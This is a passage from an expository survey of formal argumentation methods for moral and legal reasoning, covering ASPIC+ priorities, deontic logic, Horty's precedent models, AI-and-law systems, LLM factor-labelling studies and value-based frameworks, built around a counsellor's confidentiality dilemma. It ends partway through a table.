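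Modgil and Prakken illustrate the choice between the last-link and weakest-link principles with a professor who snores in a university library. Snoring is misbehaviour, people who misbehave may lose access, and professors may not lose access. If the rules are ranked as in the counsellor's case, the professor loses access under the last-link principle but not under the weakest-link principle. They report a view that the last-link principle suits legal and other normative rules, because the real conflict is between the two rules about access. They find the weakest-link principle more natural for empirical generalisations. For example, someone born in Scotland is probably Scottish, and someone Scottish probably likes whisky, but doubt about the first step should carry over to the second.

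This advice doesn't settle the counsellor's case, because B contains one rule of each kind. "Message ⇒ danger" is a generalisation about people, and "danger ⇒ ¬silent" is a norm. Applying the weakest-link principle requires ranking the reliability of an inference against the importance of a promise, and it is hard to see what such a ranking would mean.

An example from the study of norms makes the weakest-link verdict look worse. Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*, consider a corporal with three superior officers. The captain orders the heating on in winter. The major orders the window shut in winter. The colonel, who outranks the major, who outranks the captain, orders the window open whenever the heating is on. Liao and colleagues compare three procedures:

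- *Greedy* repeatedly applies the highest-ranking order that is applicable and causes no conflict. The heating goes on and the window stays shut.
- *Reduction* guesses an outcome, treats every order which that outcome triggers as unconditional, and keeps the guess if applying those orders by rank reproduces it. The heating goes on and the window opens.
- *Optimization* first selects, by rank, orders that the corporal can obey together. This excludes the captain's order, so the window stays shut and nothing requires the heating.

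Liao and colleagues prove that when no two norms have equal rank, Greedy matches the weakest link and Reduction matches the last link. The counsellor's three rules have the same structure as the three orders, so under Greedy she would conclude that the neighbour is in danger and say nothing, even though her strongest rule is to warn people in danger. Under Optimization, she would drop the inference to danger because it leads to a conflict. A corporal can avoid the conflict by leaving the heating off, but the counsellor's neighbour is no safer if she declines to infer the danger.

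The weakest-link verdict is also unstable. Li, Oren and Parsons (2016), in *On the links between argumentation-based reasoning and nonmonotonic reasoning*, show that ASPIC+ is not *cumulative*, which means that adding a conclusion to the premises can change other conclusions. Under the weakest-link principle, the counsellor accepts "danger" and stays silent. If she then adds "danger" as an axiom, the argument for warning no longer needs the weak rule, and the verdict changes to warning. One could defend this change by arguing that a confirmed danger differs from an inferred one, but a program that stored its intermediate conclusions as established facts could reverse its advice without learning anything new.

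The last link therefore seems the better choice here, and Yu and Lu also favour it for norms. But it lets a weak inference to danger trigger the duty to warn as fully as a strong one, unless someone produces an argument against the inference. It can also give encoders unintended results, because an argument with no defeasible rules automatically outranks one that has some. Suppose someone enters the client's story as a bare premise but derives "¬rehearsing" from the theatre's statement through the defeasible rule that theatres know who is in their plays. The client's argument then defeats the theatre's, whatever priorities the encoder has set, so the counsellor gives no warning.

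### Preventing incoherent results

Caminada and Amgoud (2007), in *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms*, found that several published systems could accept statements that were jointly impossible. One was the original ASPIC system, which they had helped to develop. The problem arises if the counsellor's rules mention two separate acts:

- danger ⇒ phone the neighbour
- promised ⇒ keep the confidence
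- phone the neighbour → disclose
- keep the confidence → ¬disclose

The arguments for "disclose" and "¬disclose" attack each other. But nothing attacks the recommendations to phone and to keep the confidence, because no argument concludes against either one. The program therefore outputs both recommendations, but no conclusion about whether she should disclose anything.

Caminada and Amgoud proposed *rationality postulates* to exclude such results. In the form that Modgil and Prakken use for ASPIC+, there are four, and they apply to every complete extension:

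- *Subargument closure*: if it contains an argument, it contains all of that argument's subarguments.
- *Closure under strict rules*: if strict rules lead from its conclusions to a further statement, that statement is also among its conclusions.
- *Direct consistency*: no two of its conclusions contradict each other.
- *Indirect consistency*: no contradiction appears even after one applies all the strict rules.

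The advice to phone and keep the confidence satisfies direct consistency but fails indirect consistency. The main remedy is to add the *transposition* of every strict rule. For example, if phoning always discloses, then not disclosing requires not phoning. The argument for keeping the confidence now extends to "don't phone", which rebuts the recommendation to phone. The argument for phoning extends in the same way to "don't keep the confidence", so a priority can now resolve the conflict.

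Modgil and Prakken prove that ASPIC+ satisfies all four postulates if the strict rules include their transpositions, the axioms are consistent and the preference ordering is "reasonable". A reasonable ordering, for instance, ranks arguments that cannot be attacked above all others and does not let a strict step make an argument stronger or weaker. Both link principles produce reasonable orderings. The postulates therefore guarantee that the counsellor gets coherent advice, but they do not determine whether that advice is "warn" or "stay silent".

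### Obligations, permissions and broken duties

So far "silent" has meant both that the counsellor keeps silent and that she ought to. Suppose there is a danger and she ought to warn the neighbour, but she has kept silent. Once "silent" is a fact, the second proof condition of defeasible logic makes "¬silent" unprovable, so the logic can no longer derive the duty she broke.

*Deontic* logics avoid this by marking obligations and permissions. In Yu and Lu's version, O(x) means that x is obligatory and P(x) that x is permitted. Whatever is obligatory is permitted, and x is obligatory exactly when its opposite is not permitted. O(warn) can then be true even if nobody has warned anyone. Yu and Lu also treat O(x) and O(¬x) together as a contradiction, so their logic cannot represent a real dilemma.

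Defeasible deontic logic adds these markers to defeasible rules. A permission in this logic can work much like a blocking rule. If we replace r3 with "danger ⇝ ¬silent", the promise no longer creates a duty of silence, but no duty to warn takes its place, so the counsellor may warn or stay silent. The American Counseling Association's draft code likewise only lifts the requirement of confidentiality, whereas the *Tarasoff* ruling created a duty to protect.

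A *contrary-to-duty obligation* is a duty that arises only when someone breaks another duty. Governatori and Antonino Rotolo represent these obligations with an operator, ⊗, that lists duties in order. The rule "danger ⇒ O(warn ⊗ call the police)" means that, if there is danger, the counsellor ought to warn the neighbour, and if she doesn't, she ought to call the police. The second duty takes effect only if the first was in force and she violated it.

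Ross's point about amends can't be represented in the same way, with the rule "promised ⇒ O(silent ⊗ explain to the client)". When the duty to warn prevails, the duty of silence is defeated and so was never in force. The counsellor therefore violates nothing by warning the neighbour, and the rule gives her no duty to explain. But Ross thought that she owes the client something even though she acted rightly. Defeasible deontic logic can express this remaining duty but doesn't derive it from the fact that the promise was outweighed, so the encoder has to add a separate rule, for instance "promised and ¬silent ⇒ O(explain to the client)".

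### Horty's account of reasons

John Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) offers an alternative based on default logic. A default is a rule that lets one draw a conclusion from a premise unless other information conflicts. On Horty's account, a situation triggers a default when the default's premise holds, and that premise is then a reason for the action the default supports. The danger is a reason to warn because it triggers the default "if there is danger, warn". A triggered default guides action unless it conflicts with what one has already accepted or a stronger triggered default opposes it.

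Maher, following Nute, notes a central difference between default logic and defeasible logic. If two defaults conflict and neither is stronger, default logic lets a reasoner apply either one, whereas in defeasible logic each blocks the other. Horty uses default logic, so he can get several acceptable outcomes from one case. He considers reading them either as a genuine conflict between obligations or as an obligation to do only what all the outcomes have in common.

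His theory also allows defaults about defaults. One default can exclude another from consideration, which is how he represents undercutting, and priorities can be conclusions that rest on reasons. A counsellor could then use the same language to argue about what to do and about why danger outranks a promise.

### Are the priorities merely stipulated?

A critic may say that the formalism only returns what somebody put into it. The conclusion that the counsellor should warn the neighbour depends on r3 > r1, a preference that the encoder supplied. This dependence is plain in ASPIC+, which accepts any preference ordering the user provides.

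Some systems depend less on priorities supplied in advance. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) mentions several that don't need them, including one by Modgil and Luck. Yu and Lu attach each norm to a legal or ethical principle and rank the principles, so that one ranking can settle conflicts among many norms. In Horty's theory, the reasoner can derive the ranking from further rules, but those rules may also conflict, and at some point the reasoner must accept a rule or a ranking without deriving it. Moral arguments in English also rest on something accepted without further argument, so this isn't a defect specific to formal argumentation.

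A stipulation also commits its author to more than the objection implies. The counsellor's six rules and two priorities determine a result for all sixteen combinations of the four facts. In six combinations the conclusion is to warn, in five it is to stay silent, and in the other five neither conclusion is provable. Someone who set the priorities with one case in mind is also committed to the results in the others, and a critic can search those for a result the author would reject.

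In another respect the objection is too weak, because people who agree on every priority between rules can still reach opposite verdicts. One may compare arguments by their last link and the other by their weakest, or one may enter the client's claim as a premise and the other as the result of a rule. These choices look technical, and a reader who checks only the list of priorities will miss them.

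The more serious weakness is that a priority between two rules holds in every case where both apply. Suppose the client wrote that he would throw eggs at the neighbour's car. If that counts as a danger, r3 still has priority over r1, so the counsellor must break the client's confidence even though the harm would be minor. The encoder can add a rule for minor dangers, then another for minor dangers to frail neighbours, and so on, but may come to share Ross's doubts about a general method.

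## What has AI and law shown about formal argument in practice?

Researchers have tried these methods longest in law. Lawyers argue from rules that have exceptions, and courts publish decisions that anyone can compare with a program's output. *Computational Models of Legal Argument* (Bench-Capon, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) covers this work from the 1970s to its present use by the Dutch police. Some programs start from statutes and others from decided cases. Cases matter especially for ethics because a priority drawn from a case can be narrower than a priority between two rules. The priority between rules would make the counsellor break a confidence even over a threat to throw eggs.

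### Statutes as rules with exceptions

In the 1980s Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and others wrote the British Nationality Act as a program in Prolog, a language whose programs consist of logical rules. Much of the Act translates almost directly, such as the provision that a child born in the United Kingdom is a British citizen if either parent is a citizen or is settled there. The Act also has defeasible clauses. For example, a newborn found abandoned in the country counts as born there to such a parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog suits clauses like this because it treats any statement it fails to prove as false, which is called *negation as failure*.

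Users could ask such a program how it had reached a conclusion and see the chain of rules behind it. Supplying the facts was harder. Applying the Act requires somebody to say whether a parent was "settled", and only a person who knows how courts interpret the word can answer reliably. One remedy was to add rules drawn from past cases, but these often conflict. In a trade secret dispute, for example, the owner may have disclosed the information during negotiations, which suggests that nobody breached a confidence, but the other side may have known it was confidential, which suggests the opposite. The program then produces an argument for each side and leaves the user to choose.

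Later languages represent exceptions explicitly. *Automating Defeasible Reasoning in Law* (Lim, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) describes one called L4, which has keywords for two phrases common in statutes, "subject to" and "despite". The paper's invented traffic code has three rules: cars may drive at 90 km/h on workdays, cars at 130 on highways, and sports cars at 320 on highways. The highway rule applies despite the workday rule, and the sports-car rule applies despite the highway rule but subject to the workday rule. Each provision seems clear on its own, but together they form a circle in which every rule gives way to another. The software stops when it detects this circle.

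Lim and colleagues repair the code by making the highway rule subject to the workday rule. The software then writes each exception into the rule that it limits, so that the sports-car rule, for instance, applies only on days that are not workdays. After that, ordinary deduction is enough, and a solver can test claims about the whole code, such as that no car ever has two speed limits at once. This works because the code lists all its exceptions. (Lim and colleagues also translate the rules into answer set programming, a non-monotonic method closely related to Dung's stable semantics.)

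But the repair has changed the law, because the highway rule was supposed to override the workday rule, and now a car on a highway on a workday must keep to 90. Somebody with authority has to decide where to break the circle, even though software can find it.

United Nations regulations require developers of automated vehicles to demonstrate compliance with local traffic rules, so somebody has to put those rules into a form that a machine can interpret. Researchers have modelled some of these rules in Turnip, a system by Governatori and colleagues that combines defeasible and deontic logic. Lukas Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center formalised part of the German road traffic act and reported on the experience in Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer's *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2022). They identified a central difficulty,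 the *congruence problem*, of ensuring that a rule has the same meaning in the system as in law.

An example from Yu and Lu shows how the two meanings can differ. If a car with a driver and a dog in it has an accident, the driver's safety legally comes before the dog's. If software is driving, "driver" no longer refers to a person, and a correct deduction from a literal encoding of this priority puts the software before the dog.

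### Cases as factors

HYPO, which Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley developed in the 1980s, generates arguments about trade secrets by comparing cases. It describes each case along 13 *dimensions*, such as how many outsiders learned the secret and what security measures its owner took. In each argument, one side cites a similar precedent with the outcome it wants, the other side points out differences or cites a counterexample, and the first side replies.

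In *USM*, for example, the defendant cites *Automated Systems*, in which a company lost after disclosing its information to outsiders and in negotiations. The plaintiff answers that, unlike that company, it took security measures. It also cites *Space Aero*, in which the plaintiff won despite disclosing information in negotiations. The defendant replies that the information in *USM* concerned customers and suppliers, unlike the information in *Space Aero*. HYPO produces the arguments for both sides but doesn't decide which side wins.

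Vincent Aleven and Ashley built CATO in the 1990s to teach law students how to distinguish cases. It replaces the dimensions with 26 *factors*. Each factor is a typical fact pattern that is either present or absent and always favours the same side. For instance, a signed nondisclosure agreement favours the plaintiff.

CATO also groups the factors under broader concerns, so it can generate arguments about whether a difference between two cases matters. Suppose the plaintiff in a precedent had a non-competition agreement and the plaintiff in the new case has none. The new plaintiff can downplay this difference if the new defendant knew the information was confidential, because both factors suggest that the parties had a confidential relationship.

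*Issue-based prediction* (IBP), by Ashley and Stefanie Brüninghaus, predicts which side will win a trade-secret case. It divides the claim into five issues, such as whether the owner kept the information secret. If all the factors on an issue favour one side, IBP normally predicts that this side will win the issue. If the factors conflict, it retrieves precedents with the same factors. If those precedents had different outcomes, IBP takes the majority outcome as a hypothesis and tries to explain away each exception by finding in it a decisive factor that the new case lacks. In its evaluation, IBP predicted 92% of outcomes correctly and outperformed 11 other methods.

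That figure depended on people who read the cases and assigned the factors by hand. When a program called SMILE assigned them from a description of the facts, with the rest of IBP unchanged, accuracy fell 28 points to 64%. Bench-Capon and colleagues report a similar gap at the European Court of Human Rights. A hand-encoded model of the right to a fair trial matched the court in 97% of 40 cases, while a system that learned to predict decisions directly from text averaged 74% across various rights. This comparison is looser because the test cases differ. Hand encoding may also have an unfair advantage, since the person who assigns the factors has often read an opinion that a judge wrote to justify the outcome.

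High accuracy doesn't show that a system's reasoning is right, either. Steging and colleagues trained machine-learning models on artificial cases that followed known legal rules, and found that even very accurate models had not necessarily learned those rules. Some researchers attach a logical model to a trained system to explain its predictions afterwards. Bench-Capon and colleagues object that the logical model will also produce arguments for the wrong predictions.

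### Precedent as constraint

IBP predicts what a court will do, whereas John Horty studies what earlier decisions require or permit it to do, at book length in *The Logic of Precedent* (Horty 2025). On his *reason model*, a decided case consists of its factors, its outcome and the court's reason, which is some or all of the factors that favoured the winner. The decision shows that this reason outweighed all the factors that favoured the loser.

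More exactly, a case ranks a set of factors X above a set Y if

- X contains every factor in the court's reason (reason ⊆ X), and
- Y contains only factors that favoured the loser in that case (Y ⊆ losing factors).

A collection of cases is inconsistent if it ranks some X above some Y and also Y above X. A court is free to decide a case as it sees fit, as long as its decision does not make a consistent collection inconsistent.

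In an invented trade-secret case, the defendant had signed a nondisclosure agreement and the plaintiff had taken security measures, but the plaintiff had also disclosed the information in negotiations. The court found for the plaintiff because of the agreement. A later invented case also has an agreement and a disclosure in negotiations, but the information was available from public sources as well. The later court is free to find for the plaintiff, but whether it may find for the defendant depends on the reason it gives.

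| Reason for finding for the defendant | What the decision would rank above the agreement | Consistent with the old case? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure in negotiations | The disclosure | No |
| Public availability | Public availability | Yes |
| Both | The two factors together | Yes |

A court that relies on public availability, alone or together with the disclosure, *distinguishes* the old case without contradicting it. The old ranking still holds, so the plaintiff must win a third case with only an agreement and a disclosure. If the new court relies on public availability alone, the defendant must also win any later case with public availability where an agreement is the plaintiff's only factor. If it relies on both factors together, a case with an agreement and public availability but no disclosure remains open.

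Horty's simpler *result model* ignores the court's reason, so a decision binds fewer later cases than it does under the reason model. The result model requires the same outcome only if the new case has every factor that favoured the earlier winner and no further factors against that side. Suppose a later plaintiff has an agreement but took no security measures, and the only opposing factor is a disclosure in negotiations. This plaintiff could lose under the result model, because the earlier plaintiff had taken security measures. Under the reason model the plaintiff must win, because the earlier court relied on the agreement alone.

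A ranking that comes from a case, unlike a priority between two rules, holds only until someone points to a new opposing factor. A court can then decide whether that factor matters. Horty argues in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015) that courts are better understood as gradually building a shared ordering of reasons than as making and amending rules.

The method is close to practical use. Researchers have adapted Horty's approach to classify web shops that may be fraudulent, and the Dutch police use a related system, also based on formal argumentation, to handle citizens' reports of online trade fraud.

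### When does the argument stop?

Lawyers could keep raising counterarguments indefinitely, but a trial has to end with a verdict. A *burden of proof* determines who loses if an issue remains unresolved, and a *standard of proof* determines how strong the case for a claim must be.

Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor have analysed how burdens of proof interact with argument graphs. Suppose a woman argues that she has a contract because she made an offer and a man accepted it. He replies that he was insane at the time, and the evidence about his sanity is evenly balanced. The arguments for and against his insanity defeat each other, and the argument for insanity also defeats the argument for a contract. Grounded semantics leaves all three undecided. But under Dutch and Italian law there is a contract, because a person who pleads insanity has to prove it.

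Now suppose a man on trial for manslaughter pleads self-defence, and the evidence is again evenly balanced. The graph is the same, but in most criminal proceedings he is acquitted. He has only a *burden of production*, which means he must offer some evidence of self-defence. Once he has done so, the prosecution has the *burden of persuasion* and must convince the court that he did not act in self-defence.

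The graph alone therefore cannot determine the verdict. Changing the logic doesn't help. Ambiguity blocking treats a disputed exception as unproved, so it would uphold the contract but also convict the man.

Carneades, a system by Tom Gordon and colleagues, gives each statement its own standard of proof. An argument is applicable if its premises are acceptable and none of its exceptions is. An audience supplies the weights of the arguments and the thresholds for three of the standards:

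- *Preponderance of the evidence*: some applicable argument for the statement outweighs every applicable argument against it.
- *Clear and convincing evidence*: in addition, the supporting argument's weight exceeds one threshold, and its lead over the strongest opposing argument exceeds another.
- *Beyond reasonable doubt*: in addition, the strongest opposing argument falls below a further threshold.

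Suppose the argument that the counsellor's client is dangerous has a weight of 0.7 and the strongest argument against has a weight of 0.5. The danger is then proved by a preponderance of the evidence. If the clear and convincing standard requires a lead of 0.3, the lead of 0.2 is too small to prove the danger under that standard, and the counsellor should keep the client's confidence.

Prakken and Sartor object that a standard of proof makes sense only once the burden of proof has been assigned, and that the party who bears it can change during a trial. Their most recent proposal uses ASPIC+ for arguments about which propositions need proof and allows other methods, such as probability theory, for assessing the evidence.

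A machine that gives moral advice could use the same devices when its arguments end in a tie. It might require strong evidence before recommending that the counsellor break a confidence, but much less before recommending that she ask the client another question. Legal burdens reflect a judgement about which mistakes are worse. Criminal courts put most of the burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person seems worse than acquitting a guilty one. For the machine, somebody would have to judge whether it is worse to warn a neighbour unnecessarily or to leave one unprotected.

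### Language models and legal cases

If language models could assign factors reliably, they would remove the weakness that SMILE exposed. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, had language models write passages about trade secrets and label them with CATO's factors. People checked 220 of the passages and agreed with the models' labels on 217. This looks far better than SMILE's performance, but the task was much easier. The passages were only two to four sentences long, and Zhang and Ashley had already discarded those whose intended factor the models failed to confirm. Judicial opinions are longer and usually contain several factors.

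Zhang and Ashley mainly wanted to know whether the factors can be detected in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They tested three small open models on 6,992 passages with factors and 901 without. For all 26 factors, a simple classifier using the activations almost perfectly separated passages with the factor from those without it. But a classifier using only words and pairs of words did nearly as well, so the activations may reflect vocabulary rather than the legal concept.

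One result from the smallest model supports this suspicion. The same feature appears to be the best single indicator both that information *could* be reverse-engineered and that the defendant *did* reverse-engineer it. CATO treats these as separate factors. A feature could score well on both just by responding to the topic of reverse-engineering, because most of the comparison passages have nothing to do with it.

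Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, tested how well models distinguish precedents and judge the arguments a lawyer could build on the differences. They generated pairs of trade-secret cases with four factors in each. The prompts listed the factors, so the models did not have to find them in a text. A program computed the correct answers from CATO-style formal rules. Each task had 253 test items.

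| Task | Five reasoning models | One model without extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| List the differences that could weaken the precedent | 100% | 100% |
| Decide whether a lawyer could emphasise or downplay a given difference | 65–92% | 30% |
| List all the significant differences | 11–34% | 0% |

A difference is significant if one side can emphasise it and the other cannot downplay it. An answer with one missing or extra item counted as wrong. In one example, a model labelled a difference significant because it missed another factor that supported the same concern by a different path.

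The models also tended to reason longer when they were wrong. On the second task, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens (words or pieces of words) for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as unproductive reasoning, but it may only mean that hard questions take longer and produce more errors.

These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do much better. But a conventional program already answers all three kinds of question correctly once it has the factors. Some researchers therefore propose using machine learning to assign the factors and a logical model to determine the outcome. How well this works depends on how accurately machine learning assigns factors in real cases, which neither experiment measured.

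### Can expert decisions serve as moral precedents?

Legal argument starts from authoritative texts, courts settle disputes, and judges record their reasons. Morality has none of these in the same form. IBP's 92% accuracy in predicting case outcomes has no obvious moral counterpart, because moral disputes have no official outcomes to predict.

To supply what is missing, Ilaria Canavotto and Horty have proposed that experts decide particular moral cases and that a machine treat their decisions as precedents under the reason model. Nobody would need to foresee every exception, and the machine could cite the decisions behind each verdict. WWTF, a research fund in Vienna, describes a related project by Agata Ciabattoni, Horty and Cristinel Mateis. The project aims to derive complex norms from simple decisions and to translate large collections of rules, such as traffic codes, into a form machines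 can use.

Suppose a panel of counsellors decides that, in the original case, the counsellor should warn the neighbour because the client has threatened her, despite the promise of confidentiality. The panel then considers the client who threatens to throw eggs. If its only factors are "promise" and "threat", the two cases are identical and the machine must recommend a warning. If "the harm would be minor" is also a factor, the panel can distinguish the first case and recommend silence. The method therefore solves the problem only if somebody notices that severity matters. In court, the losing side has a strong motive to find such a distinction, but a panel might need to appoint someone to argue the other side.

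The number of possible cases is another difficulty. CATO's 26 factors, 13 for each side, allow about 67 million combinations. Among those with factors on both sides, the old trade-secret case settles only 4,096, because it applies only when disclosure in negotiations is the sole opposing factor. Asking experts a well-chosen question could settle many more. For example, a decision that deception by the defendant outweighs ten opposing factors together would settle about 4.2 million. But that judgement is harder to make, and a mistake would affect all of those cases.

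Experts may also be unable to say which factors decided a case, as Ross's view of moral verdicts suggests. If the panel can give only verdicts, the machine has to use the result model, and each decision will settle fewer cases. If the panel gives reasons simpler than the judgement behind them, the machine may extend a decision to cases the panel would have decided differently.

Two panels may reach opposite verdicts on cases with the same factors. Lawyers can often resolve such conflicts by preferring the higher authority or the more recent decision. Researchers have extended Horty's approach to inconsistent collections of cases, so a machine could still give advice, but the extension can't establish which panel was right.

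Even a unanimous panel lacks a court's authority. Lower courts generally have to follow a precedent they think mistaken, partly because people rely on the law being settled, but no one has a comparable reason to follow a panel of experts when it makes a moral mistake. The proposal is more convincing as a way for an institution to set policy. A counselling service has good reason to treat similar clients alike, and a client who objects to a recommendation could find the decision behind it, then ask the panel to reconsider that decision or recognise a new factor. This would not satisfy someone who values confidentiality more than the panel does, because they would object to the whole series of decisions.

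## How can a framework represent values on which people disagree?

Two counsellors can agree on what a client has said and done but disagree on whether to warn his neighbour, because one puts people's safety first and the other puts clients' trust first. Ranking one counsellor's argument above the other's records which argument prevailed, but not the difference in values behind the disagreement. Several researchers have tried to represent that difference in the framework.

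### Audiences that rank values

*Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) starts from the philosopher Chaïm Perelman's remark that people can disagree about a decision without anyone having made an error of logic or calculation. For example, some people want higher taxes for the sake of equality, and others want lower taxes for the sake of enterprise. Both sides may accept that equality and enterprise are good, and that each policy would have the effects its supporters expect, but still disagree about which good matters more.

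A *value-based argumentation framework* adds three things to Dung's arguments and attacks: a set of values, a function val that assigns each argument the value it promotes, and a set of *audiences*. An audience is an ordering of the values. For a given audience,

X defeats Y if X attacks Y and the audience does not rank val(Y) above val(X).

An attack therefore succeeds if both arguments promote the same value or if the audience has no preference between their values. As in Amgoud and Cayrol's approach, a program then applies Dung's semantics to the attacks that succeed.

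In the counsellor's case, the promise (A) promotes trust and the threat (B) promotes safety, and the two attack each other. The play (C) and the theatre's denial (D) are claims about what happened. Bench-Capon treats fact as if it were a value that every audience ranks highest, because rejecting a fact for the sake of a value is wishful thinking. C's attack on B therefore succeeds however much an audience cares about safety. This prevents a program from accepting both the threat and the innocent explanation for it, which Amgoud and Cayrol's preferences allowed.

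| Arguments present | Accepted if safety comes first | Accepted if trust comes first |
|---|---|---|
| A | {A} | {A} |
| A, B | {B} | {A} |
| A, B, C | {C, A} | {C, A} |
| A, B, C, D | {D, B} | {D, A} |

An argument is *objectively acceptable* if it belongs to every preferred extension for every audience, and *subjectively acceptable* if it belongs to some preferred extension for at least one audience. An argument that no audience can accept is *indefensible*. Before D is added, A is objectively acceptable, so the two counsellors can agree to stay silent without settling which value matters more. Adding D makes C indefensible, and the counsellors disagree again.

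In the table, D attacks C but C does not attack D, on the assumption that the theatre is a better source than the client. Suppose instead that C and D attack each other. Both arguments have the value "fact", so no ranking of values can decide between them. The safety-first counsellor then has two preferred extensions, one in which she stays silent and one in which she warns the neighbour. The trust-first counsellor stays silent in both, so she does not need to find out whether there is a play.

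Bench-Capon proves that each audience has exactly one preferred extension, which is not empty, if every cycle of attacks includes arguments with different values. Such a cycle must contain an attack on an argument with a higher-ranking value, and that attack fails and breaks the cycle. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011) makes this condition part of the definition of a value-based framework. A program can find the extension for one audience quickly. Checking whether an argument is objectively acceptable may mean trying every ordering of the values, and there are two orderings for two values and 3,628,800 for ten. Bench-Capon expects that most disputes will involve only a few values.

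### How much do the audiences agree on?

Bench-Capon shows that audiences can agree on more than one might expect. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. He enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out, and uses some of hers. Four arguments bear on what he did, and each one after the first attacks the one before it:

- *Necessity* (life): Hal was justified, because a person may use someone else's property to save their own life.
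- *Ownership* (property): it is wrong to infringe another person's property rights.
- *Compensation* (property): if Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights.
- *Poverty* (life): Hal should be allowed the insulin even if he is too poor to pay for it, so payment can't be a condition.

With only the first three arguments, both audiences accept necessity and compensation. When the poverty argument is added, an audience that puts life first rejects compensation. Ownership is then undefeated, but it cannot defeat necessity, because life outranks property. An audience that puts property first still accepts compensation, which defeats ownership. Both audiences therefore think that Hal was justified in taking the insulin, and they disagree only about whether he must pay for it. Without values, Dung's semantics would accept poverty, reject compensation, accept ownership and so reject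 necessity, the argument that justifies Hal.

But this agreement depends on how the encoder labels the arguments. If the encoder decides that compensation promotes fairness instead of property, compensation no longer defeats ownership for an audience that ranks property above both life and fairness. That audience can then reject Hal's justification. Bench-Capon points out that an argument under attack can be objectively acceptable only if there are fewer values than arguments. Two encoders who agree about every argument and every attack could therefore reach different conclusions about whether all audiences agree, because one of them uses a longer list of values.

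A ranking of values is also coarser than a priority between two rules. If safety outranks trust, no argument from trust can defeat an argument from safety, even when the only danger is that someone will throw eggs.

### The Jiminy advisor

*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system with no fixed ranking of values or people, since there may be no agreement on one. The system gives moral advice to a machine on behalf of several *stakeholders*, such as its users, its manufacturer and the law. The stakeholders supply their norms in advance because the machine may have to act at once, leaving them no time to discuss each case by message (*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, 2026).

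Some of these norms create obligations. Others create permissions, which work as exceptions and so defeat contrary obligations. A third kind classifies things, for instance by making registration in Norway count as doing business there. The advisor goes through up to four stages and can stop at the first that leaves no conflicting obligations:

1. It works out what each stakeholder's norms recommend on their own.
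2. It puts all the stakeholders' arguments into one graph, where they can attack each other.
3. It combines norms from different stakeholders to form new arguments.
4. It applies further norms about whose norms prevail in which circumstances.

The counsellor's case needs only two stages. Suppose everyone accepts that there is a danger. The client's norm is that a promise of confidentiality requires silence, and the neighbour's is that a danger requires a warning. The professional association's norm permits disclosure when there is a danger, an exception much like the one Liao and colleagues use to illustrate permissions. At the first stage, the client's and neighbour's norms give conflicting recommendations. At the second, the association's permission defeats the client's argument, which leaves the neighbour's argument unopposed. The advisor therefore recommends a warning without anyone having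 to rank the neighbour above the client.

Liao and colleagues call such a result a moral agreement, meaning only that the accepted arguments contain no conflicting obligations. The client has not agreed to anything; the association's permission defeated his claim because the system always ranks permissions above obligations.

The paper's example requires all four stages. A smart speaker that records its users finds evidence of a threat to many lives. The legal norms are that the manufacturer's device must comply with the law and that companies doing business in Norway must comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. The users' norms are to protect their privacy and to report grave threats. The manufacturer's norm is to collect data without permission when there is a grave threat.

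| Stage | Obligations that the advisor finds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Comply with the law (law); protect privacy (users); collect data without permission (manufacturer) |
| 2 | *Either* collect data and report the threat, *or* protect privacy |
| 3 | *Either* comply with the law and the GDPR and report, *or* collect data and report, *or* comply with the GDPR and protect privacy |
| 4 | Comply with the law and the GDPR and report the threat |

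At the third stage, the manufacturer's classification of itself as doing business in Norway is combined with the law's norm about such businesses. Together they create a duty to follow the GDPR, which adds another conflict because the manufacturer's norms allow collecting data without permission. At the fourth stage, the law's norms prevail over the manufacturer's because the speaker collects data, and over the users' because the speaker has found a threat. If it had found none, the users' norms would have prevailed over the law's.

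The speaker's duty to report the threat comes from the users. The law outranks them, but none of its norms in the example requires a report. The users also have a privacy norm, which attacks the duty to report. That duty survives only because the encoding treats complying with the law and protecting privacy as contraries, so the law's argument defeats the argument for privacy. This is a strange conflict to assume when one of the laws is the GDPR. If we delete that conflict and keep every other norm, conflict and priority, the argument for privacy survives and defeats the argument for reporting, so the speaker does not report a threat to many lives.

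The fourth stage also only postpones the question of who decides. Liao and colleagues assume that somebody has already supplied the norms about whose norms prevail, and say that the source of those norms depends on the domain. In a later discussion of the system in *Advanced Intelligent Systems and Reasoning*, Pardo, van der Torre and Yu concede that stakeholders also cannot control how the advisor uses their norms. The manufacturer may not have expected its statement about Norway to count against its own policy on data. Pardo and colleagues propose a version in which software representatives of the stakeholders argue with each other, choose their own strategies and can concede or retract claims.

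### Comparing people's reasons one at a time

Neither a ranking of values nor a ranking of stakeholders takes account of how much a person stands to lose in the case at hand. Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026), in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, compare exactly that. They draw on T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is permissible if one can justify it to others by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A reason for rejecting a principle has to be

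- *personal*, which means that it concerns the interests of someone whom the act affects,
- *individual*, which means that it concerns the effect on a particular person and not on overall welfare, and
- *generic*, which means that anyone in a similar position could give it, whatever their peculiar tastes.

The framework uses ASPIC+ to build a separate argument for each person and each value at stake. Each argument is weighted by how strongly that person thinks the act promotes or violates the value. The framework discards arguments whose weight falls below the person's threshold. The remaining arguments for and against the act rebut each other, and a lighter argument cannot defeat a heavier one.

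In the example, a home assistant knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette and must decide whether to tell the person it is now talking to, perhaps the smoker's partner. Everyone's threshold is 2.

| | Smoker | Partner |
|---|---|---|
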